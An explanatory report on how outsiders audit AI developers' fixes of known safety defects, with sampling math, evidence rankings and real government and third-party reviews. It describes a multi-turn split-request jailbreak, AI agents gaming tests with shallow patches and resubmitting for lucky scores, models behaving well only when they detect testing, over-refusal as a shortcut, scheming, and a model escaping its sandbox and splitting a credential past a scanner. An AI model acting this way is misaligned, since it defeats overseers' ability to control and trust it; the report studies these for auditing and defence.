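# Auditing an AI developer's fixes of known safety defects: sampling, backlogs and sign-off

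## What an audit of safety fixes examines

In an audit of safety fixes, someone who did not make the repairs checks whether an AI developer has dealt with the safety defects it already knows about. Companies that train large AI models learn of such defects from their own testers, outside researchers, users and accidents. They repair some and leave others for later. Few people outside a company see its list of defects, so customers and regulators mostly rely on the company's account of which repairs worked.

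The vocabulary comes largely from internal auditing and software security, where following up known problems is routine. This is much less common in AI. Up to the end of 2025, outside assessors focused on what AI models could do and gave comparatively little attention to how the companies managed risk.

### The life of one finding

In a hypothetical case, a tester at an AI company asks the company's model how to make a dangerous substance, and the model refuses. The tester then splits the request into separate messages about an ingredient, a reaction and equipment. Each message looks harmless and the model answers them all, and together the answers amount to the instructions it had refused to give. The technique is real. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists conversations that wear down a model's safety limits over several turns among the methods adversarial testers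 use.

A finding is a safety defect that a tester has recorded. It goes into the register, the developer's complete list of findings, which gives the severity, owner, status and dates of each. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) likewise require auditors who finish a piece of work to name the people responsible for addressing the findings and give a planned completion date. An auditor who works from the register will not see a defect that the tester mentioned to a colleague but nobody entered.

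Next, someone grades the defect's severity, usually by considering how much harm it could do and how likely that harm is. Here the possible harm is grave, but its likelihood is debatable because the trick takes patience but not much skill. A safety researcher might grade the defect high and a product manager medium. If the grade sets the deadline for the fix, the people who have to meet it have a reason to argue for a lower grade.

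Then the company decides what to do. A fix is a change meant to remove the defect, such as retraining the model on split-up requests until it refuses them. Corrective action addresses the cause, so that the defect and others like it do not come back. For example, if the team discovers that all its safety tests consist of single messages, it could rewrite them so that every future model is tested on long conversations.

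A deferred fix is one that the developer has decided to make later, or has left undone without any decision. Both go under one name because they look the same from outside, where the finding is still open. In an orderly deferral, a named person signs a risk acceptance, which records the decision to leave the defect unfixed for a stated time. The company also puts a compensating control in place, which is a temporary safeguard that limits the harm. For the split request, that might be a person who reviews accounts with many chemistry questions. The backlog is all the findings still open on a given date.

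Three more terms apply to the last stages of handling a finding, and people often confuse them. Sign-off is a named person's formal approval that a fix, a closure or a deferral is acceptable. Closure is the developer's decision to mark the finding as resolved. Verification is a test, by someone other than the author of the fix, of whether the defect is gone. Verification may come after closure or never happen. In the invented case, the engineer retrains the model, replays the tester's original conversation and gets a refusal. The head of safety signs off, and the status changes to "closed". Only the engineer has tested the fix, and a user who splits the request into five messages instead of three may still get all the answers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that training a model to behave differently often makes only shallow changes, with the harmful capability still within reach, and that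 safeguards against direct requests may fail against indirect ones.

A register that lists fixes only as "open" or "closed" does not show the stages in between. *A brief guide to follow up*, written for internal auditors by the accountancy body ACCA, allows for actions that management has partly carried out and actions that management has completed but auditors still need to test over a period of time.

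### Three kinds of finding

What counts as evidence of a fix depends on what the fix consists of, and on that basis findings fall into three kinds.

The split request is a finding about model behaviour. The usual remedies are retraining, which changes the numbers inside the model that determine its answers, and filters, which are separate programs that score messages and block some of them. An auditor cannot read code to confirm that retraining has removed the defect. The model can also answer the same question differently on different tries, so the evidence has to be the rate at which it complies over many attempts, phrased in many ways.

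Fixes to software and infrastructure are easier to verify. Suppose a wrong permission lets contractors download the model itself. The fix is a change to code or configuration, and an auditor can read the change, confirm that it has reached the live system, and try the download. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a checklist for auditors of companies that train and distribute models, applies ordinary software security checks to such fixes. Auditors confirm that engineers tested a fix on a copy of the system before release and could reverse it afterwards, and they review tickets, patch logs and change approvals.

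A finding about procedure might be that nobody on duty at weekends has the authority to switch a model off. The company can fix this on paper in an afternoon with a new rule, or over some months by hiring, but a document recording either change proves little. An auditor has to check what staff did on later weekends, using duty rosters, logs of escalated problems and interviews, and that evidence takes time to build up.

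The Cloud Security Alliance sorts repairs differently, into those made to the model (retraining), to the data (curation) and to infrastructure (access control). In a case like the split request, the first two are hard to separate, since engineers curate data to retrain the model on it. More seriously, the list omits repairs to procedure, even though the same guideline includes "governance gaps" among the findings that need a remedy.

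A single finding can require several kinds of repair. If users can get past a filter by splitting a request across several messages, a thorough response would retrain the model, reconfigure the filter to score the whole conversation rather than only the latest message, and add a rule that no model ships without tests that span several messages. An auditor who confirms only the retraining has checked one of the three repairs, even though the register may show the finding as a single row marked "closed".

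### How it differs from testing and from investigation

An audit of fixes starts from the register of known defects and treats each entry marked closed as a claim that might be false. A first evaluation instead looks for new defects in a model. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have done this with unreleased models, and developers addressed some of the problems before release. An incident investigation works back from one harm that has happened to its causes.

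The three overlap in method, but one can't replace another. A clean evaluation is not evidence about the split request unless the evaluators tried split requests, and an investigation may produce excellent recommendations that nobody checks.

The Frontier Model Forum divides the work of outside assessors by purpose. In confirmation, they check whether the developer did its own tests properly and whether the results support its conclusions, sometimes by running the tests again. In robustness work, they test the same safety claim by methods of their own choosing. In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise or staff that it lacks. An audit of fixes looks at first like pure confirmation: the developer claims that the defect is gone, so repeat its test. For a behaviour finding that is too weak, because the engineer's replay of the original conversation would pass. The auditor also needs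 attacks that the engineer did not think of, which is robustness work. (The Forum's report leaves broader AI auditing out of its scope, so the application to fixes is an extension of its scheme.)

### Who does the auditing

Internal auditors are employees who work apart from the teams they examine. They know the company, can see the register and can come back every month, but their pay comes from the company whose fixes they judge.

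Contracted assessors are outsiders, but the developer hires them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers bring in third parties at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. That is reasonable enough for testing a new model, but it is a weakness when checking old fixes, because the developer decides when its own work is checked and how thoroughly.

Independent auditors have no financial stake in the developer and are paid the same whatever they conclude. Even these conditions may not be enough if the auditors hope to be hired again the next year. The standard warning is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed and earned about as much from it for consulting ($27 million) as for the audit ($25 million). Independence is even harder to secure in AI because many of the people who understand the systems well enough to audit them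 hold shares in the companies that build them.

In January 2026, a group of researchers proposed the most detailed scheme so far for such outside audits. Third parties with deep access to non-public information would verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, because a favourable verdict on a flagship model can be accurate and still mislead if the company also has a riskier internal model. The researchers also defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves.

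| Level | Time and access | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and a limited set of internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; a partial view inside key systems, decision records, staff interviews, information on past incidents | Problems in systems or processes outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
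| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and the authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

The researchers recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimated that an audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels, but called these estimates very uncertain. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 infeasible.

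In the case of the split request, an AAL-1 auditor could try the attack on the current model but would largely have to take the company's word for what else is in the register. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the register with decision records and interview the head of safety about the signature, but would still assume that the sampled parts are representative of the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. When the list of fixes is long, the audit's conclusions depend heavily on the first of those assumptions.

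The proposal covers earlier findings only briefly. It calls for audit reports to include recommendations for fixing any problems found, and it lists the reports of previous audits among the documents a company may hand over. It also cites with approval penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a computer system with its owner's permission and often return for several rounds as the owner repairs what they found. This is a good model for auditing fixes, but it leaves largely open who decides that a finding is closed, and on what evidence.

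### The duty to follow up

Older professions have more detailed rules for this stage. Under Standard 15.2 of the Institute of Internal Auditors, internal auditors must confirm that management has carried out the agreed actions. They ask about progress, make follow-up assessments according to risk, and keep the status of each action up to date in a tracking system. If an action is late, they must obtain an explanation from management, document it, and discuss the matter with the chief audit executive, the head of the internal audit function. The chief audit executive must then determine whether senior management, "by delay or inaction", has accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates. This last requirement is the most useful part of the standard for anyone examining a backlog, because it means the chief audit executive has to treat a finding that everyone has quietly stopped working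 on as a decision somebody made.

The rule is weaker on whether the repair worked, because it only requires auditors to confirm that management did what it planned to do. Only the accompanying guidance mentions whether the actions "effectively addressed" the finding, and it also lets auditors make follow-up assessments selectively, depending on the significance of the risk. An internal auditor could therefore come close to satisfying the standard by confirming that the company retrained its model on split requests on schedule, even if the model still answered them.

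The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines are stricter on this point. They provide for independent assessments at least once a year, in which auditors examine whether earlier findings were both resolved and verified by independent auditors. Auditors also check that accountable people, such as machine-learning leads and risk officers, formally approved the repair plans, and that someone retested the repaired models, including under attack where that applies. The engineer's private replay would not meet these guidelines as written. However, they have no rule as explicit as Standard 15.2's for repairs that are never made.

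Neither text sets a number of fixes to check. ACCA leaves that to a protocol that internal auditors agree with management. They may follow up every recommendation, only those in a certain category, or a percentage. Management therefore has a say in how many of its own fixes the auditors check. In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to sample repair records for software vulnerabilities and suggests "recent CVE incidents" (CVE is the public catalogue of known software flaws). That is a reasonable start for software, but the catalogue will not normally have an entry for a model that answers split requests.

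The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* are mandatory within the profession's own framework and took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the publisher Wolters Kluwer (2024). They apply to internal audit functions, so they do not bind a developer that has none.

An auditor who accepted all these duties, at a company with several hundred findings in its register, would face three questions. The first is whether a given defect is fixed. For the split request, that means finding out how the model responds to attacks the engineer never tried. The second is what the checked fixes show about the others, since the auditor may have time for only thirty and the company will want to make claims about all of them. The third is whether anyone can trust the approvals. For most findings, the only evidence an outsider will ever have is a name and a date, and the person who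 signed may have signed forty others that week.

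## How to show that one defect has been fixed

The register lists the split request as closed because an engineer replayed one conversation and the model refused. An auditor can ask for much stronger evidence, and the table ranks what is available from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's statement | A claim that others can hold the company to | Whether anyone did anything |
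| A closed ticket | A name and a date | Whether anyone tested the fix |
| The changed code or training record | Engineers did change something | Whether the change works, and whether users have it |
| The original failing test, rerun | The reported case no longer fails | Every other route to the same defect |
| New variants of the test | Nearby cases no longer fail | Routes that nobody thought to write down |
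| An adaptive attempt to bring the defect back | Someone adjusted to each refusal and still got nowhere | Attackers with more skill, time or access |
| A check after release | The fix holds in the version people use | Failures that monitoring does not catch |

The order has exceptions. An expert who reads a software patch may spot a mistake that no rerun would reveal. The check after release comes last because it is the only one that covers real users, but a company that relied on it alone would leave its users to find the failures. For a finding about procedure, such as that no one has the authority to switch off a model at weekends, the closest equivalent to a rerun is an unannounced drill.

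Even a plain rerun of the original demonstration catches failed fixes. In 2019 Microsoft patched a flaw in Internet Explorer that attackers were already using. Stone (2021) reports in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* that the demonstration code still worked after the patch, and Microsoft had to issue another one that November.

A good patch can also fail to reach users. The chip designer ARM released a repaired graphics driver for Android phones in October 2022. According to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), researchers found attackers exploiting the flaw in November, and Android did not fix it until April 2023. An auditor who read ARM's code in October would have found the repair in place. An AI developer leaves the same gap between repair and release if it retrains a model but keeps serving the old version to some customers.

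### Fix and corrective action

Both of those cases come from Google's yearly reviews of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a patch for them. Project Zero, the Google security research team that started the series, considers a patch complete only if it is both correct and comprehensive. A correct patch no longer allows any exploitation of the flaw, and a comprehensive patch applies the repair everywhere it is needed. Google found that vendors often block only the path that the reported exploit took.

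The Internet Explorer flaw shows what can happen when a developer fixes a flaw but not its cause. The browser's scripting engine failed to keep track of certain variables, so an attacker could make it use memory it had already released. Between December 2018 and January 2020, attackers exploited four flaws of this type. Google attributed all four exploits to the same group, which used the same method each time and had to change very little code for each new flaw. Microsoft patched a fifth, similar flaw in April 2020. In this report's terms, Microsoft made a series of fixes, but no corrective action addressed the cause in time to stop the next attack.

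Stone (2022) recommends several kinds of analysis that an auditor can ask to see. Root cause analysis identifies the underlying flaw and how it may have got in. Variant analysis looks for the same mistake elsewhere, and patch analysis compares the proposed repair with the root cause. She also encourages vendors to show their planned repair early to whoever reported the flaw. That would have been an easy way to improve the fix for the split request, since the tester probably had other versions of the trick in mind.

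A corrective action needs separate evidence. If the split-request defect arose because all the company's safety tests were single messages, the model's refusal of that request now is not evidence that the tests have changed. The auditor has to look at the test plan for the next model. A stronger check would be to run the new test suite on an old model with a known multi-message weakness and see whether the suite catches it.

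Google's reviews also give a rough idea of how often attackers benefit from incomplete patches. In 2020, 6 of the 24 zero-days that researchers caught in use were close relatives of flaws already public. The figure was at least 9 of 18 in the first half of 2022, and 17 of 41 for the whole year. These figures cover only flaws that attackers used and leave out patches that held, so they can't show what share of patches are incomplete. The rise since 2020 also does not prove that patching got worse. Google says that repairs may have become less comprehensive, defenders may have become better at recognising variants, and attackers may be exploiting more of them, and it thinks the answer is probably a combination. Attacks have continued, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025.

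### AI-written patches that pass the test

AI agents now write many repairs, and they are very good at making a failing test pass. For example, when a call has fifteen or more arguments, the compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, is supposed to pack them into a single list. Because of a wrong threshold, it sometimes left fifteen arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated the first argument as the list and read memory it should not have touched. The human developers corrected the threshold, while an AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the value was a list.

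The fix stopped the reported crash, but other operations with the same fault still crashed. When the first argument was a list, it passed the new check and the program computed a wrong answer without reporting an error.

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a set of 213 repair tasks in which the faulty code is not where the program crashes. They tested each patch by rerunning the reported crashing input, then trying automatically generated variants of it, typically a few dozen per flaw. To check whether the patch had damaged the program, they also compared its output on harmless inputs with that of a version they had repaired by hand, and ran the project's own tests. The best of eleven agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the reported crash in 97.2% of tasks. Its patches also handled all the variants in 81.7% of tasks, and passed every test in 59.2%. So about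 four in ten of the patches that stopped the reported crash were wrong, and more of these were caught by the checks for damage than by the variants.

Shen and colleagues chose tasks that penalize shortcuts, so these figures probably overstate the error rate for everyday repairs. But the habit is common. On an older, broader set of 300 tasks, 81% of the same agent's patches changed code on the path to the crash. On the 92 tasks where the human repair was elsewhere, 64% of the agent's patches still changed code on that path and passed the original test.

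*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports worse results overall, with only 24.8% of AI-written security patches fully correct. About half of the patches neither removed the flaw nor left the program working, and an ordinary test run would expose most of those. The dangerous patches are the 10.3% that passed every functional test but left the program exploitable. That share was 35% for flaws in permissions, which matters for a finding like the one about contractors who could download the model. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) checked a smaller set of 31 patches that GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote for the core of an operating system. All of them prevented the crash, but when the researchers read them, they judged 10 plausibly correct, 7 aimed at the right code but not the cause, and 14 wrong.

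People, like AI agents, write incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists examples in PyYAML, Pillow and Django, three widely used Python packages, and each led to a further flaw. But AI agents can produce incomplete fixes much faster, and an auditor who accepts "the failing test now passes" as proof will accept most of them.

### How much one clean run of a model proves

With ordinary software, the same input usually produces the same result, so one rerun is enough to check the reported case. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the single refusal the engineer saw could have been luck. *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025) reports that even when the temperature (the control for that randomness) is set to zero, output still varies with low-level details such as the timing of parallel computations.

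A short calculation shows how much luck is possible. Suppose the model fails on a share p of some large collection of prompts. A tester draws n of them at random, runs each once, and sees no failure. Each run had a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that all n were clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean sheet would turn up only one time in twenty:

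(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The upper limit is therefore about 1% with 300 clean trials and 0.1% with 3,000. This approximation fails for very small n, but the exact formula still works. For a single clean run it gives an upper limit of 95%, so one refusal is compatible with a model that gives the dangerous answer 19 times in 20.

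The limit holds only for the collection of prompts the tester drew from. Three hundred clean replays of the engineer's own conversation would support "below 1%" for that conversation but provide no evidence about a version with five messages. The trials must also be independent. If a tester writes 30 conversations and runs each ten times, and the outcome depends mostly on the conversation, the evidence is closer to that from 30 trials than 300, and the limit is nearer 10%. Grading mistakes also weaken the evidence. If a grader overlooks one dangerous answer in five, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

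A failure rate below 1% may still be too high for a grave harm. An attacker who can retry freely has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts against a model that fails 1% of the time.

Trials on the current model, however many, can't show that the defect will stay fixed in the next one. Software has the same problem. In 2016, a change to WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, undid the 2013 fix for a flaw, and attackers were exploiting that flaw in 2022. Stone recommends more comprehensive patching and regression tests, which rerun old failures on every new version. The advice also applies to models, perhaps more strongly, because nobody can identify which numbers inside a model make it refuse, whereas a programmer can see in the code that someone has removed a patch.

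A clean result may also come from a model that detects the test and behaves well only during it. Repeating the trial does not rule this out, because the model could detect the test in all 300 trials. The tester has to make the trials look like ordinary use and check for signs that the model has detected the test.

### Testing whether a repair holds on unseen cases

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment that is a good example of how to test repairs to a model's behaviour. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a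 training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator.

The agents saw scores on three to five public benchmarks, but never the test questions. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model from 60% to 80% counted as half. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean. Because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, a method that made no progress on one benchmark got zero overall, however well it did on the others.

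Chen and colleagues then tested the repairs on cases the agents had not worked on. For each problem, they hid from the agents one benchmark that tested the same mechanism in a different domain or in new scenarios. Where they could find no separate benchmark, they split an existing one and held back part of it. For prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in the text a model is reading, the hidden benchmark moved the attack into a setting where the model uses tools. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The researchers also used Petri, a program in which an AI model, here a Claude model, invents new scenarios to provoke the misbehaviour over up to five turns and grades the result. The repaired models did better on almost every problem and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

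Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test with Petri. They treat Petri as the real test because they did not use its results to select any method. Auditors should likewise rely on a test that the developer did not use to choose between repairs, because the winning repair's result on a test used to choose it is partly luck.

An improved score does not always mean that a defect has been fixed. On Petri's scale, where 10 is worst, the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 in three-turn conversations. The deception score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, so if a company closed a deception finding on that evidence, its model would still deceive.

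Chen and colleagues also tested agents that had only one benchmark to work on, roughly the position of an engineer with one reported conversation. A prompt-injection method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it had trained for. On two benchmarks it had never seen, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning that it made the model worse on the second. In a larger trial with jailbreaks, each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on unseen ones was close to zero. This is probably the best available evidence that rerunning the reported case, even many times, cannot show that a behaviour has gone.

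The checks for damage were weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it caused a clear drop on a test of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points on five of them, yet every method they reported passed. With only 200 questions, a drop had to reach roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear. They write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Anthropic's summary of the work, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, describes the result as "without degrading capabilities", which is more than the measurements support.

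The most common shortcut was to make the model refuse too many harmless requests. In a larger run, agents worked on ten problems at once in a model of 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on the combined safety score, but Chen and colleagues rejected it for this fault, which was involved in 69 of the run's 73 rejections. The best version they accepted scored 22. For the split request, the equivalent would be a model that refuses to discuss chemistry, which would pass every safety test in this section.

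In the same run, a judge also rated each conversation for signs that the model knew someone was testing it, and Chen and colleagues rejected any version that showed more of these signs than the original. This check catches a model that mentions its suspicion, but a model that notices the test and doesn't say so would get the best possible rating.

Chen and colleagues did not test the repairs after extensive further training on other tasks, so the repairs may not last. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to rely on a closed defect staying fixed in the next model.

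### The objection to patching failures one by one

Some critics think that even well-tested fixes don't address the real problem. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model, built to work on its own for long periods, had got round restrictions that its tests had not covered. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the task's instructions said to post them to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results to GitHub. In another case a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential in two and reassembled it later. OpenAI paused the model, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better. It also gave users a clearer view of long sessions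 and added monitoring that could halt a session.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length on his blog thezvi, gives OpenAI credit for the pause and for its candour. He objects that the model still puts its goals above its instructions, and that OpenAI is catching its attempts to get round those instructions without removing the motive. He argues that a developer can use such incidents to find the underlying problem, but that one that uses them to "patch the marginal issue over and over" will eventually face a serious failure. He expects more capable models to find ways round the patches that nobody has anticipated, and fears that further training could teach a model to hide its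 misalignment.

OpenAI says more capable models will keep producing failures that tests miss. It proposes to narrow the gap with longer tests, better alignment, monitoring that can intervene and more visibility for users. It says it spotted these problems because the deployment was limited and monitored. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, described the approach as "an engineering mentality".

Part of this dispute is about what OpenAI tested. The replay, as OpenAI described it, measured how well monitoring stopped bad actions. That monitoring is a compensating control. A test of the fix itself would have counted how often the retrained model tried to get around its restrictions, whether or not anything stopped it. If those attempts had become rare in situations new to the model, Mowshowitz's argument would be much weaker.

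The results of Chen and colleagues are a better reply to him, up to a point. Repairs that only covered up the reported cases should have failed on the hidden benchmark, and those that agents had developed on several benchmarks did not. But the hidden benchmark was designed to concern the same mechanism as the others, so it could not reveal a deeper cause that produces deception in one setting and sandbox escapes in another. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that someone already knows how to measure. For the rest, they cite a warning in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that automated safety research may produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. On present evidence, a careful audit can establish that a known defect has become rare, but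 no test of a single finding can settle Mowshowitz's larger worry.

### The split request, verified

The numbers below are invented. The auditor first writes down that a conversation counts as a failure if its answers, taken together, would let a competent chemist make the substance. Two chemists will grade the conversations without knowing which version of the model produced them. The auditor also sets the pass rules before anyone runs the new version.

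| Check | Pass rule | Old version | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation, 50 runs | No failures | 31 failures | 0 | 0 |
| 300 unseen split requests | No failures | 123 failures | 2 failures | 0, on 300 new ones |
| Skilled attacker, up to 20 hours | No success | Success in 15 minutes | Not run | No success |
| 600 harmless chemistry conversations | Refusals rise by less than 3 points, at 95% confidence | 12 refusals | Not run | 18 refusals |
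| Tests from earlier findings | None fails again | All passed | Not run | All passed |

The 300 split requests come from a written procedure that varies the substance, the language, the order of the questions and the number of messages (three to twelve). The engineer has seen neither the procedure nor the results. Each conversation runs once, on the live system with its filter switched on. The old version has to be tested on the same conversations, because if it also passed, the new version's pass would not show that the repair worked.

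The first repair fails on two conversations, both with more than eight messages. The engineer protests that the failure rate has dropped from 41% to under 1%, which is a big improvement. But the rule was zero failures, and two in 300 puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 2%. The engineer may not simply run the batch again, because a model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing any one batch without a failure, and about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten batches. Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

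The engineer retrains the model on longer conversations, and the auditor draws 300 new ones, since the engineer has now seen where the old ones produced failures. This time there are no failures. Requiring zero failures is harsh, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, well within the target, would fail the test almost half the time. The auditor could have chosen 1,000 conversations and allowed up to four failures, which also keeps the upper limit below 1% and would pass that model about 95% of the time. This option would have required more than three times as much grading, and the auditor would have had to choose it at the start.

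The auditor repeats the 300 conversations with the filter off, and nine fail. The verdict on the live system does not change, but the filter is preventing some of the failures, and part of the defect will return if anyone later loosens it.

The attacker's result is given in hours because the 3/n rule assumes random sampling, and an attacker chooses each attempt based on the last. If someone who broke the old version in fifteen minutes can't break the new one in twenty hours, that is good evidence that attackers with similar skill and time are unlikely to succeed.

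Harmless conversations, such as students' homework and questions about cleaning a swimming pool, are used to test for side effects. Refusals rise from 2% to 3%, and the 95% interval for the increase extends to 2.8 points, just within the rule's limit. Under this rule, a repair passes only if the data show that any increase is acceptably small. Chen and colleagues passed a method unless the data proved harm, which makes a small test easy to pass. Under the rule used here, a small test makes it harder for the developer to pass. With 200 conversations and the same refusal rates, the interval would have reached about 4 points and the repair would have failed.

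Half of the 300 conversations imitate ordinary traffic from a tutoring service, with spelling mistakes and stray remarks, to make the test harder for the model to detect. No failures occur in either half. However, the realistic half has only 150 trials, so on its own it gives an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate.

A month after release, the auditor runs another 300 conversations from that recipe on the version that customers are using, and reads a sample of the accounts that monitoring has flagged. The register then records the finding as closed for that version with that filter, with a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence on conversations from that recipe. The next version of the model gets a new test. The corrective action stays open until the company has run tests that span several messages on a new model. Until then, the auditor's only evidence of the corrective action is the new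 test plan.

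## Which AI developers' fixes outsiders have checked

The auditor in the invented case chose the attacks, wrote the pass rules in advance and returned a month after release. Outsiders who looked at real fixes in 2025 and 2026 mostly had less power. A few attacked repaired safeguards repeatedly over several months. Others read a document about the fix or only heard from the developer that it had made one.

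### Government testers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test AI models and their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic work with both under voluntary agreements.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found two security flaws and combined them with an attack on the model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says the company fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI does not mention a retest by CAISI.

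If an attack works half the time and OpenAI had changed something irrelevant, the attack would still fail half the time in a single rerun, and about 3% of the time in all of five reruns. One rerun might be enough if OpenAI repaired a software flaw that the attack depended on, but it would be far too few if OpenAI only trained the model to resist the attack. OpenAI does not say which it did.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI comes much closer to proper verification. From May 2025 its testers attacked the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. They repeated this through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the two teams met roughly every week. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards and versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.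 It also switched off some protections during testing so that UK AISI could attack parts of the safeguards separately. The auditor of the split request likewise switched off the filter to see how much of the result depended on it.

By the end, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of forbidden request, now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before the attack was ready. This testing was an adaptive attempt to bring the defect back, which is near the top of the ranking of evidence. But the testers could evidently still find such attacks, and their verdict covers the whole system rather than each defect. They had filed more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI says some led to changes in the product, some to changes in how it enforces its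 rules, and some to further training of its filters. OpenAI does not say how many of the reported defects it fixed or which ones UK AISI tried again.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect and block jailbreaks. The testers found weaknesses before and after release. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says that it patched one group of weaknesses. It also says that it restructured the whole safeguard in another case, because patching only the reported jailbreak would have left the underlying weakness in place. Few developers have described a corrective action so clearly. When it published, Anthropic was still using another recent jailbreak to improve its defences.

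Anthropic doesn't say how long its fixes took. The institutes kept their access to its latest systems, so they could have retried their old attacks, but Anthropic reports no retest results for individual attacks.

Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025, and the institutes referred readers to them. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, cited "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". UK AISI said the posts showed how the institutes work with companies to find and remedy vulnerabilities. These statements lend the accounts some support, since either institute could have objected to a false claim about its own work. But OpenAI's post, which includes UK AISI's verdict, gives no success rates for attacks before and after the changes, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards improved.

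### Assessors outside government

In November 2025 OpenAI described three kinds of work with outside assessors: independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities, reviews of its testing methods, and probing by subject experts. One of the reviews came to include a check of old findings, though none of the three kinds exists specifically for that purpose.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the harm someone could do by retraining gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI told METR which ones it had adopted and why it had declined the rest, and reported in its model card (the safety document published with a model) that it had adopted nine. METR (2025) then read OpenAI's paper on the tests and concluded that the company had at least partly addressed all six recommendations that METR considered most urgent.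 For example, an early version of one biology test had overestimated what models could do, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version.

This is the most complete published follow-up among these cases. METR gave the total number of recommendations, OpenAI accounted for those it had declined, and METR checked afterwards. The defects were in a testing procedure, so a paper reporting the new tests is reasonable evidence that OpenAI ran them. A paper would be much too weak as evidence that a developer had fixed a problem in model behaviour, such as the split request.

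Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to examine a fix for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an early method of reducing the behaviour and the stress tests that followed. Apollo was OpenAI's partner in the research, so this was an outside test but not an independent audit. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that later joint work showed how models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. A low rate of scheming after training may therefore be partly due to models recognising the test.

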